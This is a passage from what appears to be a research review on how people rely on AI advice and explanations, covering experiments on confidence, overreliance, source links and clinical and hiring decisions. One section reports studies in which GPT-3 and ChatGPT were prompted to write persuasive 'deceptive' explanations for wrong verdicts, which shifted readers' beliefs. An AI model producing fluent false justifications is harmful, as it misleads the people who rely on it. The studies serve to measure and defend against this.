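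Agreement with the system barely raised confidence. This is surprising because the estate professionals in Bauer and colleagues' study learned more from explanations that confirmed their beliefs. Von Zahn and colleagues suggest that explanations of single cases may reinforce what people already think, while an overview makes it easier for them to see what they have missed.

When two methods differ, at least one must be imperfect, but the difference doesn't show which. In both studies the system predicted better than people did, so those who doubted themselves were usually right to. A system that had learned a false pattern could have made them doubt a sound method just as easily. Von Zahn and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it. The explanation helped their participants recognize when they themselves were likely to be wrong, but they never saw the system's answer before giving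 up the case, so they had no chance to catch its wrong predictions.

People who learn to judge their own ability more accurately don't always use advice better. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people answered logic questions with a system's help. A tutorial that showed them their mistakes improved their estimates of their own performance, but explanations did not. After the tutorial, people who had overrated themselves relied on the advice more appropriately, but those who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately, perhaps because they had learned they were good at the task and now thought they were better than the system.

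### When a first impression and the advice conflict

People may also doubt themselves when the system's answer differs from their own. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) had 4,302 members of the public each read one sentence from a radiology report and decide whether it described something normal or abnormal. Some worked alone, some saw a system's verdict, and others saw both the verdict and the words it was based on, such as "normal" and "clear". Three people judged each sentence under each condition, and their majority vote counted as the answer.

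Genc and colleagues used the votes of people who worked alone as a stand-in for everyone else's first impression. Explanations made a clear difference on sentences where that first impression was wrong:

| Correct answers when the first impression was wrong | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| System wrong | 25% | 50% |

Genc and colleagues give a different explanation for each row. In the first, the system contradicts the reader's mistaken first impression, and a sensible reason gives the reader more cause to abandon it. In the second, the system makes the same mistake as the reader, but a strange reason can expose it. Some explanations of wrong verdicts listed words such as "left" or "canal" as signs of an abnormality. A reader who finds such a reason absurd may doubt the verdict, and then their own matching impression. RAIR and RSR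 leave out errors that the reader and the system share, so the second row is rare evidence that explanations can help people find these errors.

The comparison between the two columns is sound because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random. But nobody gave a first answer and then changed it, so the account of how readers came to doubt themselves is a guess. The second row also rests on little data, probably a few dozen cases, because first impressions were wrong for only 184 of the 1,048 group answers in the analysis and the system was usually right. Explanations had no significant effect on sentences that people read correctly without help.

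Explanations helped most on sentences that people working alone felt unsure about. According to the paper's abstract, explanations also helped more when the system was confident, but the regression results show a significant benefit only when the system's confidence was low.

### Confidence that rises without accuracy

The first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. Its 27 participants solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw a system's answer, and then saw either a language model's written explanation or a saliency map. At each stage they could change their answer, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

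| | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate, but not more confident, after seeing the system's answer. The explanation that followed raised their confidence slightly without improving their accuracy. The researchers found no sign that the explanation's effect depended on whether the system was right. No comparison group went through a third stage without an explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from looking at the same puzzle again. On the law-school questions in the same paper, explanations did improve accuracy.

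These results are compatible with those of von Zahn and colleagues because the two experiments measured confidence in different things. The estate agents estimated how well they would do without help, while the puzzle solvers rated their confidence in an answer that they may have taken from the system. An explanation could therefore lower an officer's confidence in their own judgement and raise their confidence in the system's recommendation. Both changes would make the officer more likely to accept the advice, including when it is wrong.

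Longer explanations can also raise people's confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a language model's answer and estimate how likely it was to be correct. The study used the older models GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

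One measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is how often the right answer has the higher confidence, across every pair of one right and one wrong answer. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about their likely mistakes that people could not get from the explanations.

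A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. The shortest version, typically nine words, stated the answer and a degree of certainty but gave no reasons. Short explanations typically had 24 to 34 words and long ones 64 to 115. People were more confident in the model's answer after short explanations than after none, and more confident still after long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones on these questions (54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance).

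UC Irvine (2025) reported in its announcement of the results that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are. The results on the multiple-choice questions support this only in part. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got 55% right and PaLM2 50%. People who expected higher scores may have had a fair idea of how these models did on ordinary questions. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones.

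An explanation's stated uncertainty was more useful than its length. People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

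But when people chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make them more accurate. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A loan officer who receives a well-founded warning can make better use of it if they can investigate further or pass the file to a colleague.

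### Ratings of trust, responsibility and understanding

Researchers can check a person's confidence against how often that person is right, but they have no such check on ratings of trust or understanding. Assigning explanations at random lets them test whether explanations change what people report, but not whether people who report more understanding actually understand more.

Even two questions about the same system can give different results. In von Zahn and colleagues' first study, the explanation raised agents' trust in the system by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, but had no significant effect on how often they expected it to be right. The researchers estimate that the rise in trust accounted for about 31% of the increase in handovers, but none of the improvement in the agents' choice of which apartments to hand over. Reported trust may therefore help predict how much people use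 a system without predicting how well they use it.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) used ratings to investigate why people give up right answers for wrong advice. They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, before and after seeing a system's verdict. About half also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers had altered the system's input data so that its verdicts were wrong half the time. Afterwards, people rated how clear the system's reasoning was, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

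People who found the system more transparent also rated it as more competent and assigned it more responsibility. Those who gave higher ratings for competence or responsibility switched more often from a right answer to wrong advice. But among people who gave similar ratings for both, those who found the system more transparent switched less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency directly helps people resist wrong advice, but does more harm than good overall because it also increases trust and makes people feel less responsible.

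The randomized part of the experiment supports much less of this. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, but their correlations with perceived competence (0.10), responsibility (0.10) and switching to wrong advice (0.11) were all small enough to be due to chance. The rest of the argument depends on ratings people gave after finishing, when someone who had often followed the system might conclude that they must have trusted it. One survey statement described the outcome as "the responsibility (contribution) of the AI", and a person who had adopted several of the system's answers could agree with that simply as a description of what had happened.

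The idea about responsibility is still plausible, because an officer who regards a decision as the system's has less reason to check it. To test it properly, researchers would have to vary responsibility themselves, for example by telling only some officers that they would have to defend their decisions.

Ratings of understanding raise a similar problem. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explainable-AI graphics, including LIME and SHAP charts. Everyone saw each graphic once alone and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. On five-point scales, the written explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used explainable-AI tools gained the most. Participants whose ratings of understanding rose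 most also tended to report the largest gains in trust.

Truss and colleagues did not test whether people could read the graphics correctly or spot a wrong prediction. They accept that the text may have taught people something or only given them an illusion of understanding. People spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance, even though the example in the paper is more than 150 words long. Many must have skimmed the text or spent less time on the graphic.

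The researchers had also instructed the language model to describe how each graphic helps users and to mention any known gains in accuracy, so the texts contained more than explanation. For instance, the text for a picture of a circuit board stated that such pictures had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the system more, but it doesn't explain how the system works. Yet the circuit board had the largest gain in rated understanding of the seven graphics.

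## Experiments that compare advice with and without explanations

A loan officer who reads a system's explanations may feel better informed but still follow the same bad recommendations. To test whether explanations change decisions, researchers give some people a system's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation. They count how often each group accepts right advice and how often it accepts wrong advice. Only the responses to wrong advice can show whether explanations help people spot errors or just persuade them, since either effect should make people accept right advice more often.

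Many early experiments reported only total accuracy, which made explanations look more useful than they were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviews eight studies in which people did better with explained advice than alone. In every one, the system alone was more accurate than the person with its help. For instance, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% with help from a system that was right 87.0% of the time. They could have improved simply by agreeing with the system more often.

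### More agreement, right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good, so that people would gain little by blindly agreeing with it. Some people judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for book reviews, and others answered 20 LSAT questions. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words behind the system's classification. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer, because no program at the time could write a reasonable one. Everyone who received advice also saw how confident the system was, so the experiment measured what explanations add to a confidence score.

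Advice with a confidence score helped on all three tasks. On beer reviews, accuracy rose from 82% for people working alone to 89% with the advice, which was better than the system's 84%. When the advice also included highlights as an explanation, accuracy was 88%. Adding explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

The totals stayed flat because two opposite changes offset each other. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw reasons for the system's answer did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong, as would be expected if the reasons had persuaded them to accept it. Highlighting phrases chosen by a person instead of the system did not significantly improve results, so poor highlights were probably not the main problem.

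Book reviews were an exception, because highlights raised people's accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong about one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this happened because most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they could see the system making mistakes they would not have made. In written comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the system, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. This account is plausible, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results.

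Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the system's advice. Of those who saw explanations and whose comments the researchers analysed, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% (17 people) mentioned using them to judge the system's reasoning. Others said the highlights helped them read faster.

### The cost of checking

If people hardly check the reasons, persuasion may be only part of the problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people decide, not necessarily consciously, whether checking is worth the trouble. A person can do the task alone, verify the advice or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes no effort but risks an error. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this choice in words, borrowing from behavioural economics. A simple version of it is that a person checks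 when:

(chance of being right after checking − chance of being right without checking) × value of being right > effort of checking

Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and checking always reveals the right answer. Checking then raises the chance of being right by 20 percentage points. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking earns an extra 10 cents on average. If a right answer earns 1 cent, checking earns an extra fifth of a cent, and most people will not bother.

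On this view, an explanation makes people less likely to accept wrong advice only if it makes the advice easier to check. It will do little when the task is so easy that people can check the advice without it, or when following the explanation takes as much work as doing the task from scratch. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues' experiments had both problems, because the reviews were too easy to judge and the LSAT arguments were too hard to follow.

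The researchers tested the idea with mazes. A simulated system named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and when the exit was wrong, the path crossed a wall. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. The five studies had 731 participants, and the researchers used data from some of them in more than one comparison.

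| What the study varied | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size, with and without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced wrong acceptance in large mazes, with no detectable effect in small or medium ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right...") | 340 | Wrong acceptance was lower with the highlighted path |
| How obvious the explanation made an error | 286 | Wrong acceptance was 0% when the path turned blue after crossing a wall (15 people) |
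| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer | 114 | Wrong acceptance was lower with the larger bonus |
| How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | People gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for highlighted paths than for written directions |

The paper gives most of these results as coefficients from a statistical model, apparently on a log-odds scale. If so, highlighting the path cut the odds that someone would accept a wrong exit in a large maze by a factor of nearly six, though the data are consistent with a factor anywhere from about two to sixteen. The larger bonus cut the odds by a factor of about two and a half.

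The last study measured how much people would give up for an explanation. They repeatedly chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the system's suggestion and a smaller payment for solving one with an explanation as well. After each choice, the computer adjusted the smaller payment to find the amount at which the person valued both options equally. People gave up about 17 credits more for an explanation in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. These sums are small, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents in the medium mazes, but both differences are in the direction the theory predicts.

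These experiments show that explanations can make people less likely to accept wrong advice, even without any other measure to make them think harder. When the explanations were written directions, which were tedious to follow, people accepted wrong advice about as often as they did with no explanation. This is evidence against the idea that people trust advice more merely because it comes with reasons.

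The paper doesn't separately report how often people accepted correct advice. In the large mazes, though, explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice and raised overall accuracy, so people can't have become suspicious enough to cancel the benefit by rejecting correct advice.

How far the results apply outside mazes is less clear. A path that crosses a wall proves that something is wrong, but few explanations of real-world advice can provide such proof. A loan officer can easily confirm an explanation's claim that an applicant changed jobs three times and still not know whether the recommendation is good.

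Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried to test the theory with questions about Wikipedia passages, using highlights to mark the answer in the text. They stopped early because the effects did not look large. They think people could easily skim even the longer passages, so the hard version of the task was not hard enough. This fits the theory, but the evidence for the theory comes from a task the researchers adopted after another had failed.

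### Language-model answers with reasons and sources

Language models usually give reasons without being asked, so designers often have to choose whether to remove them or add something else. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared reasons with links to sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented system called Theta, which was right half the time, gave an answer to each question, along with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

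| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answer usually sounded more likely.

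Explanations mostly made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Averaged across answers with and without sources, acceptance rose from 70.3% to 79.1% for right answers and from 73.2% to 79.9% for wrong ones. The increases differed more in part of the data, at 11 points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones, so that part alone might suggest that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

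How the researchers made the explanations helps explain this. They asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, and it argued fluently for both. Participants who saw an explanation without sources rated the justification, on a seven-point scale, at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Bayes' rule implies that readers can't use reasons that look equally good in both cases to judge whether an answer is right. The explanations did make readers less curious. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71.4% to 28.2% when the answer was right, and from 65.3% to 27.6% when it was wrong.

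Links to sources increased acceptance of the system's right answers and reduced acceptance of its wrong ones, by about 6 and 10 points respectively when there was no explanation. The links led to real pages that tended to be accurate, so people who opened one could find evidence independent of the system. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the system was wrong, people gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time even if they opened a link, compared with 24.2% if they had links but didn't open them and 19.5% if they had no links. People chose whether to click, so not all of the difference between those who did and those who didn't can be attributed to the links.

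Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong advice from 68.2% to 76.9%, reversing much of the reduction that the sources had produced. People may see less need to check the sources when they already have a satisfying explanation. They clicked slightly less often when they had one, but that difference could be due to chance.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Spotting such a contradiction takes no knowledge of South America, so explanations can expose errors even to people who know nothing about the subject. But people still accepted these answers about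 as often as wrong answers with no explanation (73.2%), which suggests that the contradictions only cancelled out the persuasive effect of the text. The contradictions also arose by accident, and the wrong answers to those three questions may have been more or less believable than the others.

### Why reasons helped on law-school questions

The LSAT experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* produced the strongest result in favour of explanations. Reasons written by ChatGPT-5 helped people follow the model's correct predictions and recover from its wrong ones.

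Each condition had only 20 students, who each answered ten questions, four of which the model got wrong. The recovery rates of 27.5% without reasons and 47.5% with them therefore correspond to 22 and 38 answers out of 80. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the answers were independent, but each student gave four of them, so they may not be. The paper also reports exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, which is probably a mistake. Both problems make the strength of the evidence on recovery hard to judge. The evidence for the gain in overall accuracy, from 48.5% to 72.5%, is stronger.

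"Recovery" also has a narrow meaning here. It includes people who rejected the wrong answer and chose the right one, but not those who rejected it for another wrong one. The explanations may have made more people suspicious, or they may have helped people who were already suspicious find the right answer. Both would be useful, but only the first would change how often people accepted the wrong answer.

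The expert-written reasons in this experiment came from Bansal and colleagues' study, so the two studies can be roughly compared. Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with a confidence score, and the closest match in the newer experiment is the group that saw the model's probabilities. Compared with that group, people who saw expert reasons agreed with more right predictions but recovered from about the same share of wrong ones. The favourable result therefore came from the language model's explanations, and the expert-written reasons seem no better at exposing errors than they did in the earlier study.

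Language-model explanations were less successful on visual puzzles. The same researchers gave 100 students ten missing-panel puzzles each and again set the model to be right 60% of the time. Students working alone got 24.6% right, while the groups with advice got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Those who read a language model's reasons agreed with 84.2% of its right predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The differences in recovery between the groups with advice narrowly missed statistical significance, so there is no firm evidence that written reasons did harm, and no evidence that they helped students notice errors.

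The researchers mainly suggest that readers can compare an LSAT explanation directly with the question because both are made of words. To use a written explanation of a visual puzzle, readers must first translate it into shapes and positions. Participants' ratings fit this account. On a five-point scale, they rated the clarity of the language model's reasons at 4.40 for LSAT questions and 3.50 for puzzles. They also rated the expert LSAT reasons as less clear (3.70) than the language model's. If clearer reasons take less effort to check, Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect this pattern.

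Other differences could also have produced this result. ChatGPT-5 wrote the LSAT explanations, whereas the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the puzzle explanations and sometimes needed help counting the shapes. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model or the quality of its text.

Clear wording can't be enough, though, because the explanations Kim and colleagues used were also easy to read. Readers can check an LSAT argument against the question itself, but they need outside evidence to discover that a plausible claim about the human body is false. This difference in what Fok and Weld call verifiability would explain why sources helped on factual questions but explanations did not.

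### Used cars and the comfort of agreement

Mishra and colleagues tested explanations in an experiment where each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were fair. The information on the screen was not enough to settle the answer. Participants had experience buying or judging used cars, but none dealt in them professionally. Three automotive experts had set the correct answers. The language model GPT-5.1 supplied the advice and a short rationale, which could mention only the car's visible condition or technical details. A rationale such as low mileage can be true of a car whether or not its price is fair.

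Explanations raised acceptance of right advice by about 5 points and acceptance of wrong advice by about 2. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the advice was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the same shift in behaviour was much easier to detect for right advice. Mishra and colleagues also tested directly whether explanations affected the two kinds of acceptance differently, and found no sign of a difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations made people follow good advice without also making them follow bad advice.

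Accuracy still rose by about 3 points, because people had been overruling the system too often. They rejected its advice in 30.5% of all decisions, and the advice was right in more than two thirds of those cases. When people reject this much good advice, agreeing more often makes them more accurate even if they get no better at judging which advice to reject.

A display can make people more likely to accept advice without giving reasons in words. Some participants saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing.

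The researchers had selected the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but people seem to have taken it as confirmation. The two verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in both. A loan officer who sees that a system's "income assessment" and "employment assessment" both favour rejection may likewise treat them as independent opinions, even though they come from one system.

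### Recruiters and clinicians

Most of these participants were students or paid online volunteers, who may know less than people who do the job every day, and so be less able to spot a bad reason. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) examines a professional task, choosing job candidates. Participants compared 16 two-page résumés with a list of requirements for a head of quality management and decided whether each candidate was suitable. Half of the candidates were suitable, and the advice was right for 12 candidates and wrong for four.

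Two of the five experiments included no explanations and tested only whether people responded differently to advice from a colleague than to advice from an AI system. One tested students and the other tested 242 human resources employees, who behaved much like the students despite their experience in the field. The employees judged 68.2% of candidates correctly without advice, 71.4% when the advice was right and 55.9% when it was wrong.

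The other three experiments tested explanations on students, some of whom had worked in human resources. In two of them, the system coloured words in the résumé according to how important they were to its advice. In the third, a bar for each requirement showed how far the candidate met it, in green if fully and in red if not. Cecil and colleagues expected these bars to make errors stand out, for example when every bar was green but the system still rated the candidate unsuitable.

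The table shows how explanations changed the odds of a correct decision, based on the paper's statistical models. A value above 1 means people did better with an explanation than with the same advice alone.

| Explanation | People who received advice | When advice was right | When advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured words, 60 seconds per résumé | 214 | 0.96 | 1.26 |
| Coloured words, no time limit | 95 | 1.22 | 0.75 |
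| Bars for each requirement | 208 | 1.12 | 1.07 |

None of the effects on wrong advice was statistically significant, and they pointed in different directions. Giving people unlimited time did not help, so hurry cannot be the only reason they failed to benefit. The bars also made people more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong, but not when it was right.

Cecil and colleagues conclude that explanations did not reduce reliance on wrong advice. That fairly summarizes their results, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. No recruiters took part in the experiments with explanations, so the study can't show how recruiters would use them.

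In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice came from a standard model, and the rest came from models with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

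| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to clinicians' 73.0% accuracy without AI. Biased advice lowered accuracy by about 11 points, and explanations recovered about 2 of those points, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Knowledge of the subject may be necessary for catching this kind of error, as the formal models suggest, but it was not enough here. A clinician who sees a highlight on an X-ray still has to work out that the model attended to the wrong thing and then make the diagnosis without its help.

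Other medical studies seldom separate right from wrong advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They got 82.5% right on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the areas behind its prediction. The gain from adding the highlights was not statistically significant. Everyone went through the three stages in the same order, so even a larger gain might have come from practice. The experiment was one of only eight studies (15.7% of those covered) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

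*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study included only cases in which the advice was correct. Anything that made clinicians agree with the system would therefore have improved their accuracy, including a misleading but convincing explanation.

### What pooled results hide

In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues pooled the available studies of explained advice. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a much larger analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and systems together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (a standardized difference of −0.23, usually considered small). Explanations made no clear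 difference to this result.

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, that they help on some tasks and harm on others, or that gains when the advice is right cancel losses when it is wrong, as happened with the beer reviews. Most experiments report total accuracy, which can't distinguish between these possibilities.

A study that compares explained advice with no advice will usually find a benefit, because the advice itself helps. Comparing explained advice with unexplained advice and a confidence score, as Bansal and colleagues did, is a stricter test. The two kinds of study measure different effects, so averaging their results would not estimate either.

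The same behaviour can produce different results depending on how often the system is right. The next table uses the acceptance rates that Kim and colleagues measured to show how much adding an explanation or a set of sources to the answer would have changed people's accuracy, for systems of different quality. It assumes that the rates at which people accept right answers and wrong answers stay the same however accurate the system is.

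| Share of answers that are right | Effect of explanation on accuracy | Effect of sources on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the experiment) | +3.2 points | +8.1 points |
| 75% | +7.1 points | +7.2 points |
| 90% | +9.4 points | +6.6 points |

Sources look far better than explanations when a system is right half the time, but explanations look better when it is right 90% of the time, even though they still lead people to accept more wrong answers and sources still lead them to accept fewer. As systems improve, experiments that measure only accuracy will tend to favour whatever makes people agree with the system. People might also become less willing to question a system that is usually right, which would make its remaining errors harder to catch than these figures suggest.

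## Experiments that change what the explanation says

A bank could keep a system's rejection of a loan applicant but rewrite the reasons. It could replace a line about the applicant's job changes with a better, worse or false argument, or add points in the applicant's favour. If loan officers respond differently to these versions, the content of the reasons must matter. Comparing explained with unexplained advice can't show this, because officers may respond only to the fact that the system gave a reason.

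### Arguments for the wrong verdict

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave the language model GPT-3 news headlines and trivia statements. For each one, they asked it to complete both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because...". They called the explanation that defended the correct verdict "honest" and the one that defended the wrong verdict "deceptive".

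About half of the experiment's 1,192 participants rated headlines, and the rest rated trivia. Each person judged 20 statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from the AI system and could then revise the rating. Some people saw only the verdict, and others also saw the reason. About half of the feedback was wrong.

The reported results are about headlines, and the published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), covers only the 589 people who rated them. The trivia materials may have been flawed, since the "deceptive" explanation in the example printed in the first version is that a plane's black box is bright orange, which is true.

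A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the paper reports that the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. These last two figures may be too high, because the statistical model includes terms for the difference between the effects on true and false headlines. If the figures are those terms, the actual drops were about 1.0 and 0.4. Either way, the explanation added 40% to 45% to the effect of the verdict.

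The claim in the title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, has weaker support. Ratings moved further, in either direction, after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 points for false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison. It also favours deception if people's first ratings lean towards the truth. Someone who first rates a true headline 3.5 can move up by at most 1.5 points after an honest explanation, but down by as much as 2.5 after a deceptive one.

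Kim and colleagues' later experiment also used arguments for right and wrong answers to the same questions. The false arguments were persuasive, but no more so than the true ones.

### Who resists, and which arguments fail

Danry and colleagues found that people who scored high on a measure of careful thinking had no significant protection against wrong verdicts, with or without reasons. The measure was three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In earlier research, high scorers were better at recognizing misinformation. A small benefit remains possible here too, because three of the four estimates pointed towards slight protection and three questions measure reflection only roughly.

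People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines more strongly after a deceptive explanation (0.18 points, p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest that these people were overconfident. But participants rated their knowledge after the feedback, so a convincing false explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

The researchers also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. In a valid explanation, the reason, if true, would establish the verdict. One false headline stated that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 defended the headline by describing a nationwide bus tour for a different campaign. Even if the tour was real, it wouldn't show that the organization had announced an event by that name.

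People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to recognize bad logic could protect them. Their results for true headlines don't fit this well. An invalid argument that a true headline was false should have lowered belief less than a valid one. Instead, belief was 0.31 points lower with invalid arguments, though this difference could be due to chance. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines, and the headlines with invalid ones may have been harder to believe to begin with. A better test would show some readers a valid argument and others an invalid one for the same headline.

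GPT-3 is also very old by 2026 standards, and the researchers filtered out its repetitive or irrelevant completions. Current models need much less help to write a coherent case for a false claim. The experiment is therefore better evidence that false reasons can persuade people than of how strongly they persuade people today.

### Explanations that make no sense

*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of plainly bad reasons. It asked 300 Americans to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct), before and after feedback from a simulated fact-checking system. The feedback was wrong for five of the statements.

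One group saw only a verdict. A second group also saw an implausible explanation, which might be about cats when the statement was about people, support the opposite conclusion or be vague. A third group saw the verdict with a plausible explanation that ChatGPT had written for whichever verdict the system gave. The table averages the paper's results over the ten statements. "Changed sides" means that people came to think a statement true or false after thinking the opposite or having no opinion.

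| Feedback | Moved towards the advice | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 57.5% | 24.3% |
| Verdict and implausible explanation | 59.6% | 24.9% |
| Verdict and plausible explanation | 68.8% | 35.2% |

Implausible explanations changed people's beliefs roughly as much as no explanation, even though 42% of the people who received them complained about the quality of the advice. Those who complained may have dismissed the reasons but still accepted the verdict. A loan officer could likewise find the point about job changes silly and still reject the applicant, assuming the system had some better reason.

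The result also counts against the idea that any reason is persuasive, even an empty one, as in the photocopier experiment. If that were true, the implausible explanations should have been more persuasive than the verdict alone. The comparison is imperfect, because the verdict alone began with "Based on the data collected by the system", which is itself an empty reason.

Plausible explanations persuaded people, and the effect was significant for five of the ten statements when each was tested separately. They seem to have been more effective when the advice was wrong. If the paper numbers its statements consistently, plausible explanations raised the share of people who moved towards wrong advice from 55% to 72%, and towards right advice from 60% to 66%. With only five statements of each kind, this difference may come from the particular statements. Before the feedback, most people were right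 about three of the five statements that received wrong advice. After verdicts without explanations, the majority was still right about all three. After implausible explanations, the majority was wrong about one of them, and after plausible explanations it was wrong about all three.

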